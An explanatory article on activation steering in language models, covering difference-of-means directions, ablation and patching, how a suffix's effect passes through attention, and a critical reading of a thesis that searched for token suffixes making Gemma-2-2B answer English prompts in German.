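# What steering experiments with suffix-derived directions reveal about the representations inside language models

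## What does a steering experiment do, and what could it show?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside the model while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. An experimenter adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state at some point in the computation and compares the new output with the old. For example, a suitable vector can make a model answer in German instead of English.

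Engineers value steering as a way to control a model with little compute. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, also treat it as evidence. If adding a vector makes a model answer in German, perhaps that vector is how the model represents "answer in German". This inference seems plausible when the vector comes from a suffix, a string of tokens appended to a prompt. To derive such a vector, researchers append "Answer in German" to many prompts, measure how the model's internal states change, and average the changes. They can then use the resulting vector in place of the words.

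### Inside the model

A language model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, into a vector called an embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these experiments, has 26 layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, an activation or the residual stream. From the final hidden state, the model produces logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine how likely each token is to come next.

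Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of the word "plays", which the model has to connect with the name "Jordan" elsewhere in the sentence. The other part, a small network known as an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Both add their output to it, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, can write the hidden state after layer ℓ as a running sum:

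$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the bracket holds what the two parts of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step.)

The running sum makes steering possible. Akar (2026) points out in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that anything an experimenter adds to a hidden state carries forward to every later layer. Later layers also take the altered state as input, so the addition changes what they compute. This second effect is much harder to predict from the vector alone.

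Attention lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions but not later ones. In chat models, software wraps the user's message in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These tokens come after the message and any suffix added to it, so attention can carry information from the suffix into their hidden states. The hidden states can therefore differ with and without the suffix, even though the template tokens are identical.

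### Concepts as directions

Steering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. A direction here means a vector without regard to its length. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has well-known counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they use in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a failure for one concept doesn't rule out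 linear directions for others. Results can also depend on how a researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a simple linear classifier could tell black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when the categories were "my piece" and "your piece" instead.

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that a hidden state's position along the direction shows how much of the concept is present, and the second is that adding the direction changes the concept. A 2024 theorem by Park and colleagues connects the two for concepts that come in opposed pairs, but Lee and colleagues stress that the proof covers only a model's last layer. Experimenters commonly steer in the middle and later layers. Akar, for example, builds vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of Gemma's 26. At those layers, experiments have to test whether a direction that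 measures a concept well also works well for changing it.

The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. Collect hidden states from examples that show the behaviour and from examples that do not, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two prompts with English answers give the states (1, 0) and (3, 2), and their German counterparts give (9, 2) and (1, 8). The means are (2, 1) for English and (5, 5) for German, so the difference between them is $v$ = (3, 4). Subtracting the English state from the German state in each pair gives (8, 2) and (−2, 6), which also average to (3, 4). The two procedures always agree, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

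In this toy example, neither pair's difference is close to the average, (3, 4). The average is a fair summary only when the individual differences resemble one another. Subtracting the mean of one set of vectors from the mean of another also always produces a vector, whether or not the model represents the concept linearly, or at all. Finding out what that vector does requires an intervention.

### Steering, ablation and patching

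Steering adds a scaled copy of the direction to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α is the steering strength. If an English prompt has the hidden state (2, 1), steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), the German mean. With α = 0.5 it moves halfway there, to (3.5, 3). With α = 10 it moves to (32, 41), far from all four states used to compute the direction. The natural scale of a direction is the size of the change that ordinary inputs produce at the place of intervention, which here corresponds to α of about 1. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), effects are roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and taper off beyond that.

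Ablation goes the other way and deletes whatever the hidden state contains along the direction. It needs a version of $v$ with length 1. Since (3, 4) has length 5, this unit direction is $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product $h \cdot u$, the projection, gives the amount of $h$ that lies along $u$, and ablation subtracts it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The German state (9, 2) has a projection of 5.4 + 1.6 = 7 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (4.8, −3.6), whose projection is zero. If the model stops answering in German, that behaviour depended on something the ablation removed.

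Ablation sets the projection to zero, which is below the English examples' projections of 0.6 and 3.4, so a change in behaviour might come from overshooting the English values. A null result is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that a behaviour can survive ablation because the model holds the same information elsewhere or computes the answer by another path.

Activation patching avoids made-up values by borrowing from a second run. The experimenter records a hidden state $h^*$ while the model processes one input, then puts it in place of the corresponding state while the model processes another. Patching the German state (9, 2) into the English run simply turns (2, 1) into (9, 2). A narrower version transfers only the amount along one direction:

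$$h' = h + (h^* \cdot u - h \cdot u)\,u$$

The projections are 7 and 2, so the English state moves by 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to (5, 5). Its component at right angles to $u$ doesn't change. The full patch shows that something in the borrowed state matters, and the narrow patch tests whether the part along $u$ is enough.

To score a patch, Barez and colleagues compare a number computed from the output before and after:

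$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

For verb agreement, $M$ could be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". $M$ should be positive after "The nurse". If patching in a hidden state from "The nurses" makes $M$ negative, the patched state carried grammatical number in a form that later layers could use.

### What a model contains and what it uses

Probing is an older way of studying hidden states that doesn't involve changing them. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as the language of a sentence, from hidden states alone. Sawant and Krejčí liken probes to thermometers inserted into a network's hidden layers. A probe that predicts well shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that anything depends on it, since a hidden state can hold what Barez and colleagues describe as leftovers from earlier processing,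 which no later layer uses.

A variable can therefore be readable without affecting the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) concludes that reading a variable and then steering along it is a stronger test than either step alone. Even so, both steps can succeed for unrelated reasons. A direction might separate German from English because it contains a leftover trace of the prompt's language, while a large push along it produces German by affecting some other part of the computation.

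Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Probing is on the lowest rung, association. Steering, ablation and patching are on the second, intervention, because they show what happens, on average over the tested prompts, when someone changes the hidden state. The third rung, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened on one particular input if only the hidden state had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. The researchers examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments, and words such as "encodes" and "represents" are indeed easy to read as making the stronger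 claim.

### Control, specificity and mechanism

A steering experiment can support very different claims. A control claim is that the intervention changes the output in the intended way. A specificity claim is that this direction has the effect and comparable directions of the same length do not. By analogy, a supermarket's sliding door opens when someone pushes the glass panel sideways by hand, which supports a control claim. Pushing just as hard upwards or inwards does nothing, which supports a specificity claim.

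Normally, though, a sensor above the frame detects customers and starts a motor that opens the door without their touching it. A mechanism claim is about this normal operation. For a language model, the claim is that, on ordinary inputs, the model's own computation uses what the direction encodes. Pushing the door by hand passes the first two tests but bypasses both the sensor and the motor. To learn about the sensor, someone would have to cover it and see whether the door stays shut when a customer walks up.

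Experiments on language models differ in how much of this they establish. In *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, Arnold and Gröbner (2025) had Gemma-2 complete sentences such as "The carpenter cuts the beam with a", after a context that mentioned both the carpenter's saw and a notch in the beam. The model named the instrument (the saw) 75% of the time and the attribute (the notch) 4% of the time. Reversing and amplifying the contribution of one of the model's 208 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention, lowered instruments to 33% and raised attributes to 36%. This shows control, but it was imprecise, since completions that named neither also rose, from 21% to about 31%. Scaling other heads produced markedly weaker shifts, which is evidence of specificity, though for a head instead of a direction. Arnold and Gröbner had chosen the head because its output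 already favoured instruments on unmodified runs, so they also had some initial evidence about mechanism.

*Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) describes a difference-of-means experiment by Lucchetti and Guha on code models that predict a variable's type, such as text or number. Renaming variables can make these models predict the wrong type, even though it doesn't change what the program means. Lucchetti and Guha averaged the difference between hidden states for the original and altered code, then added it back at the last token. This restored correct predictions far better than a random vector did, and vectors from Python code also corrected errors in TypeScript. The comparison with a random vector tests whether the effect is specific to the direction added. The transfer between languages hints at a shared representation of types, but it is still evidence about how the model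 behaves when steered.

The sources largely agree that successful steering does not by itself establish a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector a control handle and say that its success alone does not show that the model has an internal variable for the concept. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) states that a mechanistic claim is about the computation of the unmodified model, which a successful intervention does not necessarily reveal.

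In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that helps to separate unknown films, athletes and songs from known ones. Strong steering along the feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature to a high value from its ordinary range, at the entity's name only, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Raising the feature at that same token to the value it had reached under steering increased the share by 12 percentage points. The published steering therefore controls the behaviour, but the model appears to rely very little on this feature within its normal range.

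Claims about mechanism can have much stronger support. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, Che and Li tested 147 features tied to subject–verb agreement. Transferring the features' natural values between singular and plural sentences, in either direction, accounted for about 95% of the natural difference in the model's verb preference, so these values were enough to produce the behaviour. Removing them also removed the behaviour.

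A suffix-derived direction has one advantage over an arbitrary vector: it starts from a change that real text caused in an unmodified model, and on those inputs the later layers did turn the changed states into German. Averaging may preserve the part of the change that produced German, but it may equally preserve by-products, such as a trace of the extra words or of the longer prompt. Adding the average to a different prompt is also still an artificial intervention. Counting German answers is enough to test the control claim. The central question is whether a suffix-derived direction can also support the specificity and mechanism claims, and what evidence each would require.

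## How is a direction derived from a suffix?

There are two common ways to choose the texts for a difference of means. One is to compare a prompt with and without a suffix. The other is to compare two texts that differ only in their ending, such as the same question followed by answer A or answer B.

### With the suffix and without it

Suppose the prompt is "How do bees find flowers?" and the suffix is "Answer in German". The researcher first runs the model on the prompt alone and records the hidden states at the template positions (those of the chat-template tokens after the prompt). A second run, with the suffix appended, gives another set of states for the same template tokens. The suffix-derived direction is the difference:

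$$d_{\ell,p}(x) = h_{\ell,p}(x + \text{suffix}) - h_{\ell,p}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\ell$ the layer and $p$ the template token. The index $p$ counts template tokens, not positions in the whole text, because the suffix pushes the template along. If the prompt ends at position 10 and the suffix has three tokens, the first template token moves from position 11 to position 14. The researcher then subtracts the old state at 11 from the new state at 14. Averaging over $N$ prompts gives a single direction for each layer and template token:

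$$v_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\ell,p}(x_i)$$

Akar computed both the single-prompt and the averaged version at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and found that adding either one back without the suffix could produce German answers. Template positions are a practical choice because the template tokens are the same for every prompt and come directly before the answer, whereas the words of an answer vary from run to run. There are also several template tokens, so the signal doesn't depend on a single one.

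The template tokens have the same embeddings in both runs, so the embeddings cancel in the subtraction. Any remaining difference must have reached the template positions through attention, either directly or after further processing by the MLPs.

The differences may not be similar across prompts, so this has to be tested. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) compares hidden states at the last input token of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Two different questions with an instruction to answer in Urdu gave more similar states than one question with and without the instruction, so the instruction evidently added a large shared component to the states. The effect of an instruction to put the answer in quotation marks was only partly shared across questions. When prompts didn't contain the instruction, steering with directions derived from pairs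 of prompts with and without it raised the share of answers that followed it from about 10% to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt and no steering, the share was between 60% and 90%.

### Two endings to the same question

The best-known method of the second kind is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They started from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other shows its opposite. They used each question twice, once ending in the letter of the first option and once in the letter of the second. They recorded the hidden state at the letter, took the difference between the two versions, and averaged the differences over hundreds of questions. To steer the model, they added this average at every position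 after the user's prompt.

Since the two texts are identical up to the last token, most irrelevant content cancels, but the letter remains because it is the one thing that differs. Panickssery and colleagues found that hidden states always separate by letter, whatever the question is about. Separation by behaviour first appeared about a third of the way through the layers.

One remedy is to let A stand for the behaviour in half the questions and B in the other half, so that the difference between the letters cancels in the average. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and found that the model's response to the resulting vector still depended on the letter. On some datasets the vector moved the model more easily when the intended answer was A, and on others when it was B.

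In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated each answer's letter from its meaning. Their main dataset describes behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected in a social setting, and they labelled these options A, B and C. They derived a direction by comparing the model's states just before the answer for pairs of descriptions with different correct answers. Then they kept the direction fixed and changed which letter stood for which option.

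Under the original labels, steering towards the intended answer raised its log-likelihood relative to the alternative by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. Under one new labelling, in which A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the same direction still favoured the old letter, by 3.00, while its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33. The direction favoured the old letter under all five relabellings. One component of the direction, with 15.4% of its squared length, accounted for 96.3% of this effect.

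The result did not hold on a dataset that asks whether actions are bad, OK or good, where the direction followed the meaning more than the letter. It still matters for suffixes, because Gao and colleagues read the model's states before it had written any letter. A direction taken at the template positions could similarly contain a preference for particular opening words, such as "Die" or "Bienen", alongside or instead of anything that corresponds to German in general.

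### Why a suffix acts roughly like an added vector

A suffix can affect the template tokens only through attention, so its effect can be worked out for a single attention head. At each position, the head scores every token it can attend to, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted mean of vectors called values, one from each token.

Let $o$ be the head's output at a template position without the suffix. Write $Z_P$ for the sum of the exponentiated scores of the tokens already there, and $Z_S$ for the same sum over the suffix tokens. Let $s$ be the weighted mean of the suffix's values. With the suffix present, all the tokens share one total weight, so the new output is

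$$o' = \frac{Z_P\,o + Z_S\,s}{Z_P + Z_S} = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,s, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_S}{Z_P+Z_S}$$

The number λ is the share of attention that goes to the suffix. Subtracting the old output gives the change:

$$o' - o = \lambda\,(s - o)$$

Suppose $o$ = (2, 0), $s$ = (0, 4) and λ = 0.25. The new output is (1.5, 1), a change of (−0.5, 1). For another prompt with $o$ = (0, 2) and the same $s$ and λ, the new output is (0, 2.5), a change of (0, 0.5). The suffix therefore adds a different vector for each prompt.

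The change in each output is $\lambda s - \lambda o$, and the two changes differ only in the $-\lambda o$ term. The suffix adds $\lambda s$ = (0, 1) to both outputs. It also takes a quarter of the attention away from the existing text, which removes (0.5, 0) from the first output and (0, 0.5) from the second.

This formula predates the work on suffix-derived directions. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma et al., 2021) derived it for prefix-tuning, which trains a few extra vectors for attention to read at every layer while the model's weights stay fixed. The paper used the formula to show that prefix-tuning resembles methods that add a correction directly to the hidden state. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) described a limitation of prefix-tuning. The added vectors scale down a head's attention to all the original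 tokens by the same factor, so a head that attends to "flowers" twice as much as to "bees" will still do so afterwards.

Petrov and colleagues tested what such a restricted change can achieve. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy, and prefix-tuning gave 0%. They also trained a model on four tasks (sorting in either direction, and adding one or two to each number) without indicating which task to perform. Prefix-tuning could then select any of the four, with accuracies from 90% to 98%. A vector that makes a model answer in German could likewise select an ability the model already has, without containing the steps that produce German sentences.

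For a suffix made of text, the formula is simplest in the first layer. Prefix-tuning uses the same trained vectors for every prompt, and Petrov and colleagues note that their result still holds if those vectors come after the prompt. The result doesn't hold when the suffix enters only as input to the first layer, as text does. From the first layer on, the suffix tokens attend to the prompt, so their values in later layers contain information about bees as well as an instruction about German. The mean value $s$ in those layers therefore varies with the prompt.

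The share λ also varies, because it depends on how strongly the head's query matches the suffix compared with the other tokens. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore writes it as λ(x), and finds that it stays constant only for special settings of the head's weights. The suffix also changes the first layer's output, which alters the queries, keys and values that the second layer computes. Relative attention to "bees" and "flowers" can therefore shift in the second layer, even though the suffix couldn't shift it directly in the first.

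### From one prompt to many

For any single prompt, it is possible to remove the suffix and compensate exactly. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a change to the weights of the following MLP can stand in for any continuous stretch of context. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of that MLP, $a$ the attention output without the stretch, and $\delta$ the change in attention output that the stretch causes. The smallest sufficient change is

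$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The altered matrix maps $a$ to $Wa + W\delta$, which is what the original matrix would have produced with the context present. In models like Gemma, which add each part's output to the hidden state, the exact replacement also needs a vector, much like a steering vector. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to every token position, to later layers and to blocks with normalisation, and confirmed it on small regression tasks.

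The replacement is exact only for the token and prompt it was computed from. In the example above, take $W$ to be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The weight change for the first prompt turns (2, 0) into the required (1.5, 1). But it has no effect on vectors at right angles to (2, 0), so it doesn't change the second prompt's (0, 2), which needs a change of (0, 0.5).

The theorem also holds for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned to represent an instruction as a vector. Dherin and colleagues describe $\delta$ as an analytical device that compares two runs, not a quantity the model computes in either.

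No single vector is right for every prompt, so a natural choice is the one with the smallest total error. If error means squared distance from the individual changes, that vector is their average. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) present this result in *Transmuting prompts into weights* as a justification for the usual practice of averaging. The average can still be far from the individual changes, though. For example, if the changes for two prompts are (−0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), their average is (−0.25, 0.75). It differs from each by about 0.35, which is roughly a third of the length of the first change and 70% of the length of the second.

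Mazzawi and colleagues tested how much of a prompt this kind of compression preserves in Gemma 3 1B. They replaced an instruction with an average vector and a fitted weight change at every layer. Without the instruction, the altered model added and multiplied numbers with 100% accuracy, the same as the original model with the instruction. It scored 93% on translating French words into English, compared with the original's 97%, and 48% on naming a country's capital, compared with 79%. They also stored small invented dictionaries this way, and accuracy fell sharply when they phrased the question differently from the examples used to compute the changes. All these scores include the fitted weight changes, so an average vector alone may do worse.

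### What else the difference contains

Averaging reduces the parts of the difference that vary from prompt to prompt, but it keeps any by-products that the prompts share.

The loss of attention to the prompt is one such by-product. A suffix whose values averaged to zero would supply nothing, but with λ = 0.25 it would still change an output of (2, 0) by (−0.5, 0). The mean original output over the two example prompts is (1, 1), so this loss contributes (−0.25, −0.25) to the averaged direction. The suffix supplied the remaining (0, 1). Adding the averaged direction to a new prompt therefore also subtracts some typical prompt content, which could make the model's answer depend less on the question, an effect unrelated to the language of the answer.

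Another by-product comes from the change in position. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models encode position so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. A 20-token suffix puts the template 20 tokens further from every word of the prompt, which changes the scores and therefore $o$. Text placed before the prompt wouldn't do this, because it moves the prompt and the template together. A neutral suffix of the same length can help separate the effect of the instruction from such by-products and from any trace of the longer input or the extra words.

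### Which positions a suffix can change

A suffix can't alter the hidden states of the prompt tokens before it, because tokens can't attend to later ones. In the bee example, the states for "bees" and "flowers" are the same at every layer with and without "Answer in German". The model has to combine the instruction with the question at the tokens of the suffix, the template or the answer. An instruction placed before the prompt can also alter the hidden states of the question, since every token of the question can attend to it.

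An experimenter can add a steering vector at any token position. Activation Addition, an earlier method that Panickssery and colleagues describe, takes the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts and adds it at the first token position of a new text. The altered state can then affect every later position. Steering at the prompt tokens with a suffix-derived direction changes states that the suffix could not have changed, because it comes after them, even if the output looks the same.

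A suffix and an added vector also act differently while the model writes its answer. Each new token can attend to the suffix, and the share of attention it gives the suffix can vary from token to token. If the vector is added only at the template positions, the answer tokens have no suffix to attend to, and the vector affects them only through the altered template. Contrastive activation addition adds the vector at every answer token, but always the same vector at the same strength.

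### Where to read the signal

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, measured how much these choices matter for control. They tested three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 20 target behaviours, including mentioning coffee or cats, writing in a happy tone or with many emoji, and giving nonsensical answers. A separate language model judged the outputs, and an output counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

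The researchers derived vectors from three kinds of source text. One was a prompt that asked for the behaviour, another the same prompt followed by an answer that showed it, and the third the answer alone. From each text they took either the hidden state at the last token or the mean over all tokens. They then steered in the same way in every case, searching over the same layers and strengths and keeping the best score. The success rates, averaged over models, behaviours and several methods for turning states into vectors, were:

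| Source text | Last token | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The answer-only texts were the weakest source, even though they were full of the behaviour in question, and the best source was text that only requested it. In Llama, success ranged from 6.0% to 33.6% when only the source text and the reading position varied. The ranking was different in Qwen, where the mean over prompt and answer (52.7%) slightly beat the last token of the prompt (50.6%).

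Choosing the best layers and strength for each source inflates the absolute scores, so Ye and colleagues repeated the main comparison with settings chosen on separate questions. Directions derived from the last token of the prompt still scored higher than those derived from the mean over the answer, by 20 percentage points in Llama, 29 in Qwen and 28 in Gemma.

The proposed explanation is that the useful signal lies where the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than where it has already done so. Tasks such as giving the opposite of "big" test this more cleanly, because the task is largely complete once the model has written "small". On these tasks, directions taken from states just before the answer steered far better than directions averaged over text that included the answer. The explanation can also account for why the mean over prompt and answer did well on tone and style.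 A cheerful answer has to stay cheerful, so many of its tokens come just before more cheerful text.

Ye and colleagues removed one component of the vectors computed from prompt and answer, the component along a direction computed from states just before the behaviour. Success fell from 52% to 31% in Gemma, from 53% to 33% in Qwen and from 23% to 15% in Llama, so much of the vectors' effect had come from that component.

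States just before an answer also contain much that is unrelated to the behaviour, such as the question and the chat format. To remove it, the researchers ran the model again with the same final question and opening words of the answer, but without the instruction and examples that called for the behaviour. They then subtracted the resulting state from the original. For vectors made by averaging, this raised success from 29% to 86% in Gemma, from 41% to 73% in Qwen and from 17% to 55% in Llama. When they instead subtracted states taken from texts that called for neutral behaviour, the success rates were 60%, 58% and 35%, respectively.

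The method used by Ye and colleagues is close to the suffix construction. Both compare the model's activations on the same prompt with and without an instruction, just before the model answers. Their result suggests that template positions are a good place to look for a direction that controls the output. But Ye and colleagues put the instruction before the question, where it could influence how the model processed every word of the question. A suffix comes after the question, so a direction derived from it can only reflect processing that happens after the question ends.

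## Does the derived direction reproduce what the suffix does?

To test whether a direction captures a suffix's effect, an experimenter can remove the suffix, add the direction at the template positions instead, and see whether the model behaves as it did with the suffix. Akar did this in a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich that aimed to make models answer English prompts in German. The suffixes were tokens chosen by an automatic search, not written instructions such as "Answer in German". The search chose them to imitate an existing steering vector, which makes the result harder to interpret.

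### From a vector to a suffix and back

Akar first took the difference between the mean hidden states for German and English versions of the same prompts and answers, using the second-to-last token of each answer. Doing this at four layers gave one vector per layer.

These vectors then defined a target. For each test prompt, Akar ran the model without a suffix, added the vectors with α = 2 at every template position, and recorded the resulting hidden states. The search looked for a suffix $s$ that would bring the unsteered model close to this target, measured by squared distance:

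$$L(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \lVert h_{\ell,p}(x+s) - t_{\ell,p}\rVert^2$$

Here $t_{\ell,p}$ is the target state at layer $\ell$ and template token $p$. If the target is (8, 9) and the suffix produces (6, 4), that position contributes 2² + 5² = 29. The measure doesn't include the model's answer, so a separate test is needed to check whether the answer is in German.

Finally, Akar recovered a vector from the change that each suffix made, and steered each prompt either with the vector from its own suffix or with the average over all 30. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

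| Intervention | German answers (of 30) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector, α = 2 | 27 | 90.0% | 74–97% |
| Suffix | 26 | 86.7% | 70–95% |
| Average recovered vector, α = 1 | 20 | 66.7% | 49–81% |
| Average recovered vector, α = 2 | 24 | 80.0% | 63–90% |
| Each prompt's own recovered vector, α = 1 | 15 | 50.0% | 33–67% |
| Each prompt's own recovered vector, α = 2 | 19 | 63.3% | 46–78% |

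A language-detection program classified the answers, and repetitive text didn't count as a success. The program sometimes misclassified short German answers that contained English names or titles.

Suffixes worked even better in other models, with success rates of 100% in Llama-3.2-3B and 96.7% in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. But Akar recovered vectors only for Gemma-2-2B, so the evidence that a direction can replace its suffix comes from one model and one behaviour.

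The recovered vectors clearly support a control claim, since even the weakest version made the model answer half of the English prompts in German. Akar goes further and takes the result as support for an equivalence between suffixes and steering vectors. Similar success rates are weak evidence for that, because the same answer can come from different computations, as Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) point out in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

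### How precise are the scores?

Thirty prompts leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual error bar assumes that observed rates vary around the true rate in a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found this approximation unreliable for small tests. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals in the paper's simulations contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For the original vector's 27 successes out of 30, the usual method gives an interval from 79% to an impossible 101%. For Llama's 30 out of 30, it gives an interval of zero width.

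Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the table above uses. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

With 20 successes out of 30, this comes to 0.648 ± 0.160, or about 49% to 81%.

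The interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for randomness in the search, which can find a different suffix each time. Akar ran most experiments only once. Akar also chose α = 2 because the suffix succeeded most often at that value on these same 30 prompts, which probably makes the suffix's score slightly too high.

Comparisons between rows of the table also need care. At α = 2, the average recovered vector produced three fewer German answers than the original vector. If the two vectors were equally good and disagreed on only those three prompts, all three disagreements would favour the same vector a quarter of the time. The recovered vector may therefore be as good as the original, or considerably worse.

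The average recovered vector beat the individual ones by five prompts at both strengths. A plausible reason is that averaging reduces the quirks of each suffix, but the gap could also be normal variation between runs. When Akar stored the model's weights at a higher numerical precision and repeated the suffix search with α = 1, successes rose from 16 to 21, a difference Akar considered within that normal variation.

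### Why the test is partly circular

The search selected suffixes for their resemblance to the original vector's effect. Write $v$ for the original vector at one layer and $e$ for the error that remained after the search. The hidden state with the suffix is then

$$h(x+s) = h(x) + 2v + e$$

so the recovered vector is $2v + e$.

With a perfect match, $e$ would be zero and the recovered vector would be exactly twice the original. It would work because the original works, whether or not the model uses $v$ when it chooses a language on ordinary inputs. A match would therefore show that the procedure preserved the original vector, but would be no evidence that the model normally uses it.

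The match wasn't perfect, so the round trip gives some information. In the runs that Akar tracked, the distance to the target fell quickly at first and then levelled off. If the match had been exact, the recovered vector at α = 1 would have been the same intervention as the original at α = 2 and scored 90%. The average version scored 66.7%, and the individual versions scored 50%.

One explanation is that the suffixes moved the hidden states in roughly the right direction but not far enough. In the two-number example, the original vector is (3, 4), so the target is (6, 8) away from the starting state, a distance of 10. Suppose the suffix moves the state by (4, 3) instead. This covers 4.8 of the 10 units in the intended direction and adds 1.4 units at right angles to it. Doubling the recovered vector covers 9.6 of the 10 units but also increases the unwanted movement to 2.8. This would fit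 the higher success at α = 2.

Alternatively, much of the recovered vector's effect might come from $e$, which could contain a different cause of German answers. Akar doesn't report the angle between the recovered and original vectors at each layer or the ratio of their lengths, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The thesis also doesn't include an ablation or a comparison with random vectors of the same length, so it can't show that the effect is specific to this direction or that the suffix's effect depends on it. Akar also tested the average recovered vector on the same 30 prompts used to compute it.

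Steering at four layers makes the comparison harder to interpret. Hidden states are running sums, so the difference at layer 14 already includes what the suffix changed by layer 10. Suppose the suffix adds 3 units by layer 10 and 1 more by layer 14, so the measured differences are 3 and 4. Adding both differences during a run gives 7 units at layer 14, while the suffix produced only 4. This calculation ignores how the layers in between respond to the first addition.

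*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) distinguishes the accumulated effect of an instruction up to a layer from the part added at that layer. The accumulated effect suits steering at a single layer, while steering at every layer calls for only the part each layer adds. Akar's recovered vectors are accumulated effects added at four layers, so even at α = 1 they don't recreate the suffix's hidden states beyond the first of those layers.

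For the same reason, a low similarity between the recovered and original vectors would be hard to interpret. Heyman and Vandeputte trained two kinds of steering, each with a vector at every layer, to imitate the hidden states produced by a written instruction. The two could produce similar hidden states even where their vectors at the same layer had little in common, because different sets of vectors can distribute a similar overall change differently across the layers.

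### Does a closer match produce more German?

If the target state causes the model to answer in German, suffixes that come closer to it should work better. Akar tested this indirectly by letting the search use any vectors in place of the embeddings of real tokens. This allowed the resulting continuous suffix to get closer to the target than any suffix made of text.

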